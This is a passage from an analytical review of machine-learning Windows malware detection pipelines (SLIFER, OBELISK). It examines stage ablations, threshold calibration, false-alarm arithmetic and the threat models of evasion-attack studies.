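Ponte and colleagues conclude that signatures contribute more to SLIFER's robustness than dynamic analysis does. To find out, they removed one stage at a time and ran the 388 altered files through what was left. The table gives the share flagged under both error policies, with the loss from removing a stage in brackets (arithmetic):

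| Version of SLIFER | Failures called harmless | Failures called malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86% | 93% |
| Without signatures | 71% (15 points) | 89% (4 points) |
| Without dynamic analysis | 76% (10 points) | 76% (17 points) |

Removing signatures hurts the pipeline more than removing dynamic analysis if failures count as harmless (first column), but this conclusion reverses if they count as malicious (second column).

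The published rates imply that about 93 of the 388 files get past the signatures, MalConv and the tree and reach the emulator. Nebula flags about 39 of these, another 27 fail in the emulator, and Nebula analyses the remaining 27 but lets them through. Dynamic analysis is credited with 39 detections if failures count as harmless, and 66 if they count as malicious.

Treating emulator failures as malicious also reduces the number of files that only signatures catch. When failures are treated as harmless, removing signatures would let about 58 more files pass. Roughly 43 of those crash the emulator, so the malicious policy would catch them without signatures. Nebula analyses the other 15 but classifies them as harmless, so only signatures catch them under either policy.

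Leaving failures out of the results, as many studies do, also favours dynamic analysis. With failures excluded, removing signatures lowers the result by about 6 points and removing dynamic analysis lowers it by about 16 (arithmetic). But each version is then scored on a different set of files, because without signatures many more files reach the emulator and fail.

Neither column measures how well the two stages recognise malware. A crash gives SLIFER very little information about a program, so the 17 points reflect the emulator's failures more than Nebula's ability to recognise malware. The 15 points for signatures also partly reflect those failures, since the emulator could not run most of the files in question. With a more reliable emulator, Nebula might catch some of them, and the gap would narrow or reverse. The headline is true of SLIFER as Ponte and colleagues built it, under this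 attack, by a margin of about 20 files, but it is weak support for any general claim about signatures and dynamic analysis.

Removing one stage at a time also fails to measure overlap between stages. It credits a stage only with the files that no other stage catches, so a file that both a signature and Nebula would flag adds nothing to either score.

The result also depends on the attack and on the thresholds. Appending content got 469 of the same 1,000 samples past the tree, more than adding sections did, and SLIFER flagged 87% of them. About 61 passed, or 6% of the original 1,000. Ponte and colleagues repeated both tests after choosing new thresholds for the whole pipeline, which lowered the tree's from 0.82 to 0.44 and Nebula's from 0.97 to 0.70. These are the points lost by removing each stage (arithmetic):

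| Attack and thresholds | Harmless policy: no signatures | Harmless policy: no dynamic analysis | Malicious policy: no signatures | Malicious policy: no dynamic analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sections, original thresholds | 15 | 10 | 4 | 17 |
| New sections, new thresholds | 9 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Appended content, original thresholds | 10 | 7 | 1 | 15 |
| Appended content, new thresholds | 8 | 9 | 1 | 15 |

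Under the malicious policy, dynamic analysis matters more than signatures in every row. Under the harmless policy, signatures matter more in three rows, and dynamic analysis matters more in the last row by one point. That point is about five files, and Nebula can score the same file differently on two runs, so the last row is best read as a tie.

With the new thresholds, SLIFER flagged 88% of the altered files under one attack and 89% under the other, two percentage points more than before in each case. Ponte and colleagues count this as a gain in robustness, but the files had been altered to evade the old thresholds. GAMMA could stop as soon as a file's score fell below 0.82, which might leave the file at, say, 0.6, still above the new threshold of 0.44. An attacker who aimed for a score below 0.44 from the start would probably erase some or all of the gain.

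### Training a model only on what the rules miss

If signatures stop a quarter or a third of all malware before any model runs, the model never has to classify those files. Training it on them may waste time, or even teach it patterns that don't help it classify the remaining files. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, tested this by removing from the training data every file that a rule matched.

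Their main pool held 76,506 malware samples and 41,952 harmless programs. Most of the malware came from January 2022, and the pool also included SLIFER's older collection. They set aside a tenth of it as a first test set and used SLIFER's newer collection, from April 2022, as a second. The signatures were again about 2,700 public rules, with an allowlist for files that come with Windows. The rules matched these shares of each set:

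| Files | Malware matched | Harmless programs matched |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 24% | 0.94% |
| First test set | 23% | 0.96% |
| Second test set (April 2022) | 34% | 0.89% |

The rules did better on the later malware than on the earlier, which is unusual for signatures. This does not show that they can anticipate new threats, because SLIFER's rules came from the same five public collections as late as November 2023. Although the second test set was new to the models, the rules' writers could already have analysed malware from April 2022. The set is also SLIFER's newer collection, so the 34% confirms SLIFER's figure for signatures but is not independent evidence for it.

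Filtering removed 16,329 malware samples and left about 52,500 for training. Ponte and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the EMBER features: boosted trees and a support vector machine, which classifies a program by its similarity to selected training examples. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, trees trained on the filtered data and placed behind the signatures did about as well on the first test set as trees trained on all the data, and better on the second. The same was true of the support vector machine at a slightly higher false-alarm rate.

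They then attacked both kinds of system with GAMMA, using 100 malware samples from each of seven types. The attack could draw on 10, 20, 30 or 50 harmless sections from either Windows 10 programs or the Chocolatey package collection. With Chocolatey content, detection by the systems with signatures fell or stayed about the same at 10 and 20 sections but rose again at 30 and 50, although larger additions would be expected to lower it.

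Most of this reversal came from a single harmless program, a telemetry tool that reports usage data to its developer. The tool was among the sources only in the two larger settings. One rule looks for the kind of content the tool contains, but the rule's writer had added an exception for the tool itself. An attacker who tested the tool against the signatures beforehand would therefore have found no match. When GAMMA copied fragments of the tool into malware, the exception no longer applied and the rule matched.

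Injecting more content therefore made these files easier to detect, but only because of one source program. With a different choice of 50 sections, detection might have kept falling. For the trees, Ponte and colleagues also weakened GAMMA's size penalty in the two larger settings, so both the penalty and the number of sections changed along the curve.

Overall, the systems with signatures were more robust than the models alone, even when the added content came from Windows programs. This does not show that filtered training makes a model more robust, because the models trained on all the data had no signatures in front of them. The two groups of models therefore differed in both training data and defences. A fairer comparison would have put the same signatures in front of both groups.

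The OBELISK study comes closer to that comparison, because all its versions begin with signatures. Ponte and colleagues found that training the later stages on less data did not improve robustness, and the version that was most robust against almost all attackers was trained on all the data. The gain in the 2025 study therefore probably came from the signatures, not the filtering. Filtering's advantage is that it saves training time with little loss in ordinary detection.

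### A floor under the false-alarm rate

The rules also flagged nearly 1% of harmless programs, and no adjustment of the model can undo that. If r is the share of harmless programs that the rules flag and f is the share of the rest that the model flags, then

false-alarm rate of the system = r + (1 − r) × f.

Raising the model's threshold can reduce f to zero, but the system's rate cannot fall below r. An operator who wants a rate of 0.1% cannot reach it with these rules at any threshold.

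Even a 1% limit on false alarms lets the model add very few to those the rules already raise. The first test set has 4,162 harmless programs, so the limit is 41 false alarms. The rules raise about 40, and the model may add only about one. In the second test set, the rules flag 89 of 10,000 harmless programs and the limit is 100, so the model may add 11. The filtered trees matched the others despite this handicap, but on the first test set the comparison depends on the scores of one or two harmless files.

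Some of these false alarms may not be mistakes. Ponte and colleagues looked up the files on VirusTotal and found grayware (files that fewer than five antivirus products had flagged) and legitimate Python installers. Only the alarms on the installers are clearly wrong. If a customer would want to know about some of the grayware, the rules' real false-alarm rate is lower than the measured one.

The way people write and share public rules is also part of the problem. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) reports that practitioners often exchange and maintain these rules ad hoc, with inconsistent detection results. The rules in the 2025 study came from several such collections, and nobody had tested them together on a large set of harmless programs.

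Ponte and colleagues call their results preliminary for several reasons. They did not remove imprecise rules, partly because that might have favoured their own system. They tested only two kinds of model, neither of them a deep neural network, and did not explore all the settings of either. The only attack they used was GAMMA's section injection, and other attacks might leave different traces for rules to detect. The systems had no dynamic stage. They also acknowledge that some harmless training programs came from the same period as the test programs, which could make the models look better than they would on new software.

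For the OBELISK study, Ponte and colleagues gathered public signatures again in April 2025 and discarded every one that flagged even a single harmless program in their training data, which left 236. On the test set, these correctly classified about 13% of all programs and raised a negligible number of false alarms. The false-alarm floor in the earlier study therefore came from its choice of signatures and is not inherent to using them. A vendor who selects signatures this way still has to repeat the check as new software appears, because a signature that passed earlier may flag a harmless program released later.

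## How the attacker's assumed knowledge changes the result

In SLIFER's attack test, the attacker had a copy of the EMBER tree but not the signatures, which stopped many of the altered files. An attacker who had read the signatures might have avoided them. Every robustness figure depends on assumptions like these, which researchers set out in a threat model that describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Most studies of Windows malware agree that the attacker wants working malware to pass and can change a file before sending it. They differ much more in what they let the attacker know about the detector.

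### Knowing the detector

The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the training data, the model's design and settings, and any defences added to it. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit files and receive verdicts. A gray-box attacker's knowledge is anywhere in between, such as knowing which features the model takes but not the model itself.

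NIST calls attacks without knowledge of the detector the most practical, and describes full knowledge as a very strong assumption that is useful mainly for testing the worst case. For antivirus products, partial knowledge may be the most realistic assumption, because vendors install part of the detector on customers' machines. In the OBELISK study, Ponte and colleagues point out that signatures often run locally, vendors also put static models on customers' computers, and dynamic analysis may run in the cloud. An attacker who buys the product could therefore reverse-engineer the signatures and static models, but not dynamic analysis that runs in the cloud.

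According to NIST, the field has a history of publishing defences that held up against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

### Copying the target or questioning it

An attacker who cannot inspect a detector can still attack it in two ways. In a transfer attack, the attacker alters a malicious file until it evades a substitute detector, such as a public model, and then submits it to the target. The attacker gets no feedback from the target while altering the file, so the attack works only if the two detectors make similar mistakes. In a query attack, the attacker submits a version of the file to the target, uses the output to choose the next change, and repeats this until a version evades detection. The output may be a score or only a verdict. A score is more useful because it shows whether a change helped even when the file is still over the detection threshold.

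The Gmail study by Nasr and colleagues shows how much a transfer attack depends on the substitute. Magika, the network that identifies file types for Gmail, was public, so they could first attack an exact copy. Changing five bytes fooled it on 90% of files, if they ignored whether the files still worked. They then trained a substitute with the same design on similar data, but with a different random starting point. Files they prepared against this substitute fooled Magika only 35% of the time, even with ten changed bytes.

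Keeping the exact model private protects it less than the 35% success rate suggests. When Nasr and colleagues trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once, the success rate approached that of the attack on the exact copy. Hiding which parts of a file the model reads helped only until the attacker had enough substitutes, at which point the attack again succeeded more than 90% of the time. Sending test files to the target to narrow down the hidden settings reduced the effort the attack required. The 35% therefore reflects the attacker's resources as much as the target's robustness.

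Query attacks can also succeed with few queries. *REPLICANT* (2026) presents an attack that learns a policy for choosing its changes, and reports that 78.8% of samples evaded malware detectors within twenty queries each. Studies of GAMMA usually allow hundreds. Evading some detectors may take that many, but a defender can't rely on an attacker needing them.

### A defence that watched the questions

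Microsoft's evasion competition gave contestants full knowledge of the detectors in its first year, 2019, and almost none in 2020. *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) reports that the 2019 contestants had open access to three static models, and that several bypassed all three completely. In 2020, contestants could only submit files to hosted detectors, which returned "malicious" or "harmless" without a score. The ranking took the number of queries into account, and the organisers ran the final files in a sandbox to check that they still worked. Other researchers supplied some of the detectors through a separate contest for defenders.

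PEberus won that contest. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes how it combined several kinds of classifier with measures to address differences between how a detector reads a file and how Windows does. It also had a stateful defence, which recorded earlier submissions and looked for series of similar ones. A query attack tends to produce such a series because each new version of setup.exe differs only slightly from the last.

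The evasion rate against PEberus was 23%, compared with 58% and 94% for the other two detectors. Attackers did get past it with malware that was encrypted inside another program and decrypted only at run time, so a detector that never runs the file had little of the original to examine. Monitoring queries does little against a disguise that works after a few attempts, because the attacker never sends a long series of similar files. The leading attacker in the competition needed 741 queries in total.

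Similarity between queries was also a weak warning sign of attacks on malware detectors in general. Rashid and Such (2023) tested several stateful defences designed for other fields, such as image recognition, and found them much less effective for malware. One of these looked for similar queries from the same account, so an attacker could evade it by opening several accounts. Their own defence, *MalProtect*, pools the queries from all users. It scores recent queries on several indicators, including the distance between them and the features they share, and another model uses these scores to predict whether an attack is under way.

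Rashid and Such report that MalProtect reduced the success of query attacks by more than 80% on both Android and Windows malware, and that even an attacker who knew all about it had little success. They tested it on lists of features rather than real programs, so the result has the usual limits of feature-space work. A vendor can also monitor only the queries that reach its servers, so an attacker who buys a product that works offline can test as many files as they like on a disconnected machine.

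### OBELISK and the early release of files

OBELISK, which Ponte and colleagues presented in September 2026, runs its stages in the same order as SLIFER. It starts with signatures and an allowlist, then applies one static model (1,000 boosted trees on EMBER features) and finally Nebula. It does not use MalConv. Its main novelty is that the static model can release a file as well as block it.

In the standard version, the static model has one cut-off. A file that scores above it is malicious, and every other file goes to the emulator. The filtered versions have two cut-offs, which a single small number d determines. If p is the static model's estimate of the probability that a file is malware, then

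- p ≤ d: release the file as harmless,
- p ≥ 1 − d: block it as malicious,
- d < p < 1 − d: run it in the emulator and let Nebula decide.

Ponte and colleagues tried twelve values of d, from 0.0001 to about 0.037. Even the largest looks cautious, since it releases only files that the model considers at least 96% likely to be harmless. These are the outcomes for four possible scores at three of the values:

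| Static score of setup.exe | d = 0.0001 | d = 0.0032 | d = 0.037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Emulate | Emulate | Block |
| 0.50 | Emulate | Emulate | Emulate |
| 0.02 | Emulate | Emulate | Release |
| 0.001 | Emulate | Release | Release |

Increasing d widens both the range of scores at which files are released and the range at which they are blocked, so the emulator has less work. The filtered versions save time on harmless files, since most of these get very low scores.

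Filtering can also reduce the training data, as it did in the 2025 study of rules. The three filtered versions, which Ponte and colleagues call OBV1, OBV2 and OBV3, apply this idea to progressively more of the pipeline:

| Version | Static model's cut-offs | Static model's training files | Nebula's training reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV1 | Two | 100,212 | 67,611 |
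| OBV2 | Two | 79,319 | 67,611 |
| OBV3 | Two | 79,319 | 59,461 to 3,373, depending on d |

In OBV2 and OBV3, the static model learns only from files that the signatures and the allowlist leave undecided. In OBV3, Nebula also learns only from files the static model is unsure about, and a larger d leaves fewer of these. Twelve values of d for each filtered version, plus the standard version, make 37 pipelines. Ponte and colleagues set each pipeline's last threshold to give about 1% false alarms.

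### Four attackers

Ponte and colleagues attacked all 37 pipelines under four threat models:

| Threat model | Rules | Static model | What the attacker prepares files against |
|---|---|---|---|
| TM1 | Unknown | Unknown | A public substitute |
| TM2 | Known | Unknown | The real rules and the substitute |
| TM3 | Unknown | Known | The real static model |
| TM4 | Known | Known | The real rules and the real static model |

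None of the four attackers knows anything about Nebula or the real thresholds, so even TM4 is a case of partial knowledge. An attacker who has the static model instead picks a plausible threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate on a different set of files.

The TM1 attacker, whom Ponte and colleagues describe as having no knowledge, prepares files against a substitute similar to OBELISK's static model. The substitute is a public set of boosted trees trained on EMBER's files, and it uses the same kind of features. An attacker who prepared files against a less similar model, such as a byte-level network, might do worse. The gap between TM1 and TM3 therefore probably understates how much it helps to keep a static model's general design secret.

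The evaluation of OBELISK used three attacks to alter 700 malware samples, 100 of each of seven types. Two attacks used GAMMA, one with content from Chocolatey packages and the other with content from Windows 11 files. The third appended up to 1.5 KB to each file. The attacks could make up to 500 queries per sample, but only to the target listed in the last column of the table. Because they received no output from the complete pipeline, they are all transfer attacks with respect to OBELISK as a whole, even though each used queries to prepare its files.

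The scores are worst-case scores, so a sample counts as evasive if at least one attack in the set gets it past the pipeline, and as detected otherwise. For example, three attacks on the same 100 samples might get 20, 15 and 10 of them through. If the second and third attacks succeed only on samples that the first also gets through, the worst-case detection rate is 80%. If no sample gets through with more than one attack, the rate is 55%. Averaging the detection rates over the three attacks would give 85% in both cases.

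This worst-case scoring suits an attacker who can send several versions of the same malware and needs only one to work. Adding an attack can lower the score but never raise it, so two worst-case scores are comparable only if they cover the same number of attacks. Ponte and colleagues prepared three sets of altered files for each of the threat models TM1 and TM2 but six for each of TM3 and TM4, because they attacked two versions of the static model. If all six counted against every pipeline, part of the difference between the threat models would come from the number of attempts rather than from what the attacker knows.

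### What happens when the attacker knows the rules

As the attacker's knowledge increased from TM1 to TM4, a larger share of the altered files fooled both the model they were prepared against and the real pipeline.

The attacker's knowledge had its clearest effect on the signatures. In the standard version, they stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them (TM1 and TM3) and about 25% when the attacker did (TM2 and TM4). Knowing the static model made little difference to this share. The static model and Nebula could still stop files that got past the signatures, so the share of attacks that evaded the whole pipeline did not necessarily rise by 50 percentage points.

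The 75% is surprisingly high, because the 13% of unaltered test files that these signatures classified correctly works out to only about 30% of the malware. The signatures therefore stopped far more of the altered malware than they would probably have stopped of the originals, most likely because the harmless content GAMMA added triggered them. Once the attacker chose content that matched no signature, the share of malware the signatures stopped fell to about what they catch on ordinary malware. They still recognised malware as well as before, but no longer benefited from the attacker's careless choice of content.

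The size of that advantage may depend heavily on which harmless programs the attacker copies from. In the experiments, sections from Windows 11 files never set off a signature, while sections from Chocolatey packages sometimes did. An attacker who used only Windows content would have avoided these detections without reading the signature rules.

The breakdown by stage also needs some caution because of the worst-case scoring. If all three versions of a sample fail to evade detection, one may have matched a signature while another reached Nebula, so the choice of which stage to credit is partly a convention.

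### When releasing files early becomes a shortcut

The standard version was the most robust under almost all the threat models and tied with other pipelines under TM3. OBV1 and OBV2 came next, at intermediate values of d, and OBV3 was the least robust.

A large d is dangerous because the attacker may need to fool only the static model, the stage for which attack software is easiest to find. If an altered setup.exe had a static score of 0.02, the standard version would send it to the emulator, where Nebula might still recognise its behaviour. A version with d = 0.037 would release it at once. Ponte and colleagues found that OBV3 with the largest d released a visible share of the attacks this way.

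OBV1 and OBV2 were most robust when d was about 0.003 or 0.005, near the middle of the series, so a very small d was not the safest choice either. Ponte and colleagues attribute the lower detection rates on ordinary files at small values of d to Nebula's lower accuracy, which probably explains the lower robustness here too. With d = 0.0001, the static model can block a file only if its score is at least 0.9999. A file that scores 0.99 goes to Nebula, which may then clear it. The second cut-off can thus weaken a pipeline by releasing files too early if it is too large, or by sending clear cases to a less reliable model if it is too small.

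Ponte and colleagues recommend OBV1 with d at about 0.003 to a vendor that has the resources for the training but needs quick answers, and they describe its robustness as close to that of the standard version. Early release is therefore not a serious weakness in itself. The risk depends largely on how low an attacker has to push the score before the pipeline releases a file.

Reducing Nebula's training data did more damage. In OBV3 with the largest d, Nebula was trained on only 3,373 reports, about 5% of the full number, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that had got past the first two stages. The same pipeline was among the best on ordinary files, with a detection rate of about 96%, because the static model decides most of those cases and Nebula's weakness has little effect. A vendor that tested the pipeline without attacks would therefore have missed the weakness.

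The small number of reports may be only part of the cause. The reports also came from the programs for which the static model's output was least certain, and malware that an attacker has disguised may have little in common with those programs. Training Nebula on 3,373 reports chosen at random would show whether the number of reports or the way they were selected matters more.

### Attacks that only slow the system down

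An attack can slow the pipeline down even if the pipeline catches every file. Added content makes files larger, so feature extraction takes longer. More importantly, a file that gets past the signatures and the static model has to run in the emulator. A signature might catch the original setup.exe in a few hundredths of a second, but an altered version that reaches Nebula takes over eight seconds, most of it emulation.

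Someone who sent 10,000 such files would occupy a single emulator for about 22 hours (our calculation). NIST classes attacks that use up a system's time or energy as attacks on availability, a separate category from evasion. Ponte and colleagues did not deliberately attempt such an attack, but they plan to study whether an attacker could overload the dynamic stage this way. Early release, which makes evasion easier, may offer some protection against overloading because fewer files reach the emulator.

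### Why the real robustness may be lower

OBELISK's attackers never received the whole pipeline's verdict on a file. An attacker who did could submit the same altered files and keep modifying those that were detected, and so would get at least as many samples through as the transfer attack does, possibly many more. The detection rate in a transfer test is therefore an upper limit on the pipeline's robustness.

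This holds for the best attack an opponent could mount, but not for every query attack. A query attack that starts from scratch and stops after a few queries could easily do worse than an attack transferred from a good substitute model. The limit may also be far above the real figure, because the test included no attempts to disguise the malware's behaviour or crash the emulator, and the evaluation excluded files that cannot be emulated.

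Stronger attackers could change the ranking of the pipelines, so their existence doesn't reinforce the comparison by Ponte and colleagues, who argue that it does. Suppose that a transfer test gives one pipeline a detection rate of 80% and another 70%. These rates are upper limits on detection under the best attack, which might reduce the first to 40% and the second only to 60%. The ranking would hold if stronger attacks lowered every pipeline's detection rate by about the same amount, but they may not. An attack on Nebula, for instance, might lower detection most in the pipelines that rely on it most. The finding that a wide release range gives attackers a shortcut is safer, because it follows from the design and not only from the ranking.

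They left out query attacks on the whole pipeline because of the time needed. The standard version takes at least four seconds per file, so repeating the experiment on it would require

700 samples × 500 queries × 4 seconds = 1,400,000 seconds,

or about 16 days if the queries ran one at a time (arithmetic). The four seconds are an average that includes files the early stages stop. As the attack improved its files, more of them would reach the emulator, which would push the total towards the 33 days that emulating every query would take.

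This is a good reason not to attack all 37 pipelines, but it is less convincing for one or two. Thirty emulators working in parallel could finish the standard version in 13 to 26 hours (arithmetic). But *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) ran MalGuise with 30 parallel processes against a purely static Windows detector, with at most 240 search steps per file (arithmetic), and still called much larger searches impractical because MalGuise was so slow. A reasonable compromise would be to use fewer samples and attack only the five pipelines that Ponte and colleagues chose for their analysis by stage.

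A real attacker has much less to do than a researcher. At four seconds per query, disguising one piece of malware takes about 33 minutes with 500 queries and 80 seconds with 20. The time needed to run these attacks kept them out of the study, but it would hardly deter a real attacker unless the vendor limits or monitors queries.

### Whether hidden rules are a legitimate defence

Signatures accounted for three times as large a share of the stopped attacks when the attacker did not know them. Whether this counts as robustness is debatable, since the gain could disappear as soon as an attacker obtains the rules.

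Nasr and colleagues compare a detector's secrets to two that are standard in computer security, encryption keys and the random placement of programs in memory. Both protect a system only as long as an attacker can't predict them. Their defence of Magika uses a secret key to scramble a file's bytes with one round of a standard encryption method before the model reads them, which adds less than a microsecond per file. An attacker who knew the method and trained 512 substitute models with other keys gained little from them. The defence offers no protection against an attacker who has both the key and the model.

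Signatures are less suitable as a secret than a key is. A vendor can replace a key with another random one, although replacing Magika's would also require retraining the model. A new signature takes an analyst's work and has to describe real malware. Anyone who buys the product can also get access to the signatures that run on customers' computers. OBELISK's 236 signatures weren't secret to begin with, because they all came from public collections. An attacker could gather the same collections and avoid matching any signature in them, without knowing which ones Ponte and colleagues had kept.

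An attacker who can submit files to the pipeline may not need to know its rules, because the verdicts show which additions cause an alarm and the attacker can then drop them. This takes more queries than it would if the attacker knew the rules, and a stateful defence might detect them, but it means that hiding the rules protects mainly against transfer attacks.

Keeping detection rules private still has some value. In the 2025 study of rules, the telemetry tool triggered a signature only after GAMMA had copied fragments of it, and Ponte and colleagues note that checking every combination of a rule's conditions in advance would quickly become unmanageable. A vendor that keeps its rules private, runs them only on its own servers and limits queries could make attacks considerably slower and more expensive.

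Hidden rules are therefore a legitimate defence in use but a poor basis for claiming robustness. For the signatures in OBELISK's standard version, the figure to plan with is the 25% that remained after the attacker knew them. The other 50 points are useful only while the rules stay secret, so a vendor that relies on them needs replacement rules ready and a way to tell when the current ones have leaked.

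## Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

The choice of threshold can decide which detector looks better, even without an attack. On SLIFER's newer collection, the pipeline caught 89% of the malware, while the EMBER tree, one of its stages, caught 75%. But SLIFER also raised false alarms on 6.4% of harmless programs, compared with only 0.28% for the tree. Results from separate studies are even harder to compare. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Windows malware detectors, argues that published studies all report excellent accuracy and very few false alarms, but under experimental settings too different for direct comparison.

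Anyone can raise a detector's detection rate by accepting more false alarms. A program that flags every file detects 100% of malware but is useless. If one detector catches more malware than another and raises fewer false alarms, it is better at those settings. If it catches more but also raises more false alarms, either detector could be better, or both could be the same model at different thresholds.

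Comparing two detectors at the same false-alarm rate shows which is better only at that rate. Suppose detector A catches 80% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 90% at 5%, while detector B catches 60% and 97% at those rates. A is better for a vendor who can tolerate very few false alarms, but not for someone who can tolerate many.

### How false alarms add up in a pipeline

Because one alarm is enough for SLIFER, its false-alarm rate depends on how often its stages flag the same harmless programs. If the stages have false-alarm rates f₁ to f₄ on the same files, the rate F of the whole pipeline must satisfy

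largest of f₁ to f₄ ≤ F ≤ f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄.

Ponte and colleagues measured each stage separately and also the pipeline with and without emulation, which makes it possible to check where SLIFER falls between these limits (sums by arithmetic):

| Stage | Newer collection, own rate | Sum so far | Pipeline's measured rate | Older collection, own rate | Sum so far | Pipeline's measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
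| Signatures | 0.89% | 0.89% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 0.52% | 0.52% |
| MalConv | 4.8% | 5.69% | – | 2.0% | 2.52% | – |
| EMBER tree | 0.28% | 5.97% | 5.8% | 0.41% | 2.93% | 2.5% |
| Nebula | 0.78% | 6.75% | 6.4% | 2.3% | 5.23% | 4.1% |

On the newer collection, the four stages would raise a total of about 675 false alarms on the 10,000 harmless programs if each ran alone. The pipeline flagged about 640 of these programs, close to that upper limit, so the stages mostly raise false alarms on different programs. MalConv accounts for about 480 of the 640. The stages overlapped more on the older collection, where the pipeline's total was about a fifth below the sum of the stages' separate totals.

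The stages' detections overlap far more than their false alarms do. On the newer collection, the stages detect 34%, 74%, 75% and 41% of the malware, which adds up to 224%, yet the pipeline detects 89%. Chaining the stages therefore produces a false-alarm rate close to the sum of their individual rates, while much of the malware that a new stage detects would have been caught by another stage.

A pipeline can have an unacceptable total false-alarm rate even if each stage's rate is acceptable. A vendor with a limit of 1% for the whole product has to divide that 1% among the stages.

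### SLIFER against its own tree

Ponte and colleagues did compare the detectors at similar false-alarm rates. They split both collections in half, used one half to choose new thresholds for SLIFER, and found that the pipeline then had a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. They gave each single model the threshold that produced the same rate, and tested everything on the other half. These are the results on the newer collection, with failed analyses counted as harmless:

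| Detector | Detection, stock thresholds | False alarms, stock thresholds | Detection, new thresholds | False alarms, new thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIFER | 89% | 6.4% | 92% | 6.1% |
| EMBER tree | 75% | 0.28% | 95% | 7.1% |
| Quo Vadis | 80% | 0.92% | 89% | 6.5% |
| MalConv | 74% | 4.8% | 76% | 5.7% |
| Nebula | 41% | 0.78% | 47% | 4.2% |

At the same false-alarm rate, SLIFER's 14-point lead over the tree becomes a three-point deficit. Lowering the tree's threshold raised its detection rate by 20 points, without new training or extra stages.

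The new false-alarm rates still differ by a point, so SLIFER might be ahead if the tree also had a rate of 6.1%. A hypothetical detector could apply the tree's low threshold to a random 85% of files and its stock threshold to the rest. It would flag about 6.1% of harmless programs and 92% of malware, the same as SLIFER. The tree can therefore roughly match SLIFER, and a single well-chosen threshold would normally do a little better than a random mixture. These calculated figures are approximate because the stock rates come from the whole collection and the new ones from half of it.

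On the older collection, SLIFER detected 94% of the malware with its stock thresholds and the tree detected 91%, but SLIFER's false-alarm rate was 4.1%, ten times the tree's 0.41%. With the new thresholds, SLIFER still detected 94%, but its false-alarm rate rose to 5.2%, close to the tree's 5.0%. Lowering a threshold cannot lose detections, so the tree should still detect at least about 91%. SLIFER therefore leads by at most about three points, and its lead may have disappeared here too.

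Ponte and colleagues conclude that SLIFER outperforms the best static, dynamic and hybrid models, with the highest detection rate and few false alarms. With stock thresholds, it has the highest detection rate on both collections, but also the highest false-alarm rate. On the newer collection, the retuned SLIFER catches more malware than Quo Vadis with slightly fewer false alarms, and its detection rate is 16 points higher than MalConv's at a similar false-alarm rate. Only the tree matches or beats it. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss the new thresholds, calling the tree the best performer and SLIFER slightly worse at detection, but they leave it out of their conclusion.

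Specialists expect the tree to perform well. In a presentation on malware detectors, sAIfer Lab (2025), the research group of SLIFER's co-developer Fabio Roli, said that models built on extracted features are appealing because they combine very low false-alarm rates with very high detection. It also described their drawbacks, such as that no features can be extracted from some files.

### What the threshold search rewarded

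Ponte and colleagues call their choice of thresholds "calibration". They tried 28 values, from 0.44 to 0.98 in steps of 0.02, for each of SLIFER's three models (28³ = 21,952 combinations) and kept the combination with the highest F1. MalConv's threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.76, so it flags only files with high scores and more files go on to the tree. The tree and Nebula got the lower thresholds that SLIFER also used in the repeated attack tests.

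The tree's new threshold, 0.44, is the lowest value the search allowed, so a lower one might have given a higher F1. The published rates are some evidence for this. SLIFER flags everything the tree flags at 0.44 and detects 92% of the newer collection, so the tree alone can detect at most 92% at that threshold. The tree that detected 95% must therefore have used a lower threshold, outside SLIFER's search range.

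This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to SLIFER. A pipeline can nearly match its best stage if the other models' thresholds are so high that they hardly ever raise an alarm. With the tree at its lower threshold and MalConv and Nebula at such high ones, SLIFER would detect at least 95% of the newer collection with at most about 8% false alarms, because the signatures can add no more than 0.96 points to the tree's 7.1%. The results therefore give no evidence that chaining the stages beats using the tree alone, but they don't show that a pipeline must be worse than its best stage.

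Choosing by F1 also pushed the search towards high false-alarm rates. If T is the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate and h the number of harmless files for each malicious one, F1 can be written as

F1 = 2T / (1 + T + hF).

F1 depends on false alarms only through hF, where h is the number of harmless programs per malware sample and F is the false-alarm rate, so false alarms matter little when h is small. The two collections together contain 22,482 malware samples and 13,446 harmless programs, which makes h about 0.6. Near SLIFER's final setting, raising the detection rate by one percentage point therefore improves F1 as long as the false-alarm rate rises by less than about 1.9 points (calculated from these counts). If 1% of files were malware, h would be 99 and that limit would be less than 0.08 points.

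Which of the tree's two thresholds gives the higher F1 depends on the proportion of malware in the data. On the newer collection, lowering the threshold from its stock value raises F1 from 85% to 96%. If only 1% of samples were malware and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, we calculate that the same change would reduce F1 from 74% to 21%. A threshold search on realistic traffic would therefore have rejected the lower threshold.

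### How often an alarm is right

A customer who has to deal with the alarms cares about precision, which falls as malware becomes rarer. If π is the share of files that are malware, then

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Applied to the newer collection's rates, the formula gives these values (arithmetic):

| Share of files that are malware | Tree, stock threshold | Tree, lower threshold | SLIFER, new thresholds |
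|---|---|---|---|
| 64%, as in the test | 99.8% | 96% | 96% |
| 10% | 97% | 60% | 63% |
| 1% | 73% | 12% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 21% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

When 1% of programs are malware, about three in four of the stock tree's alarms are right, compared with roughly one in eight of SLIFER's, even though all three settings look excellent in the test. The table uses the same detection and false-alarm rates for every share of malware, but those rates may change if a customer's programs differ from the ones in the test.

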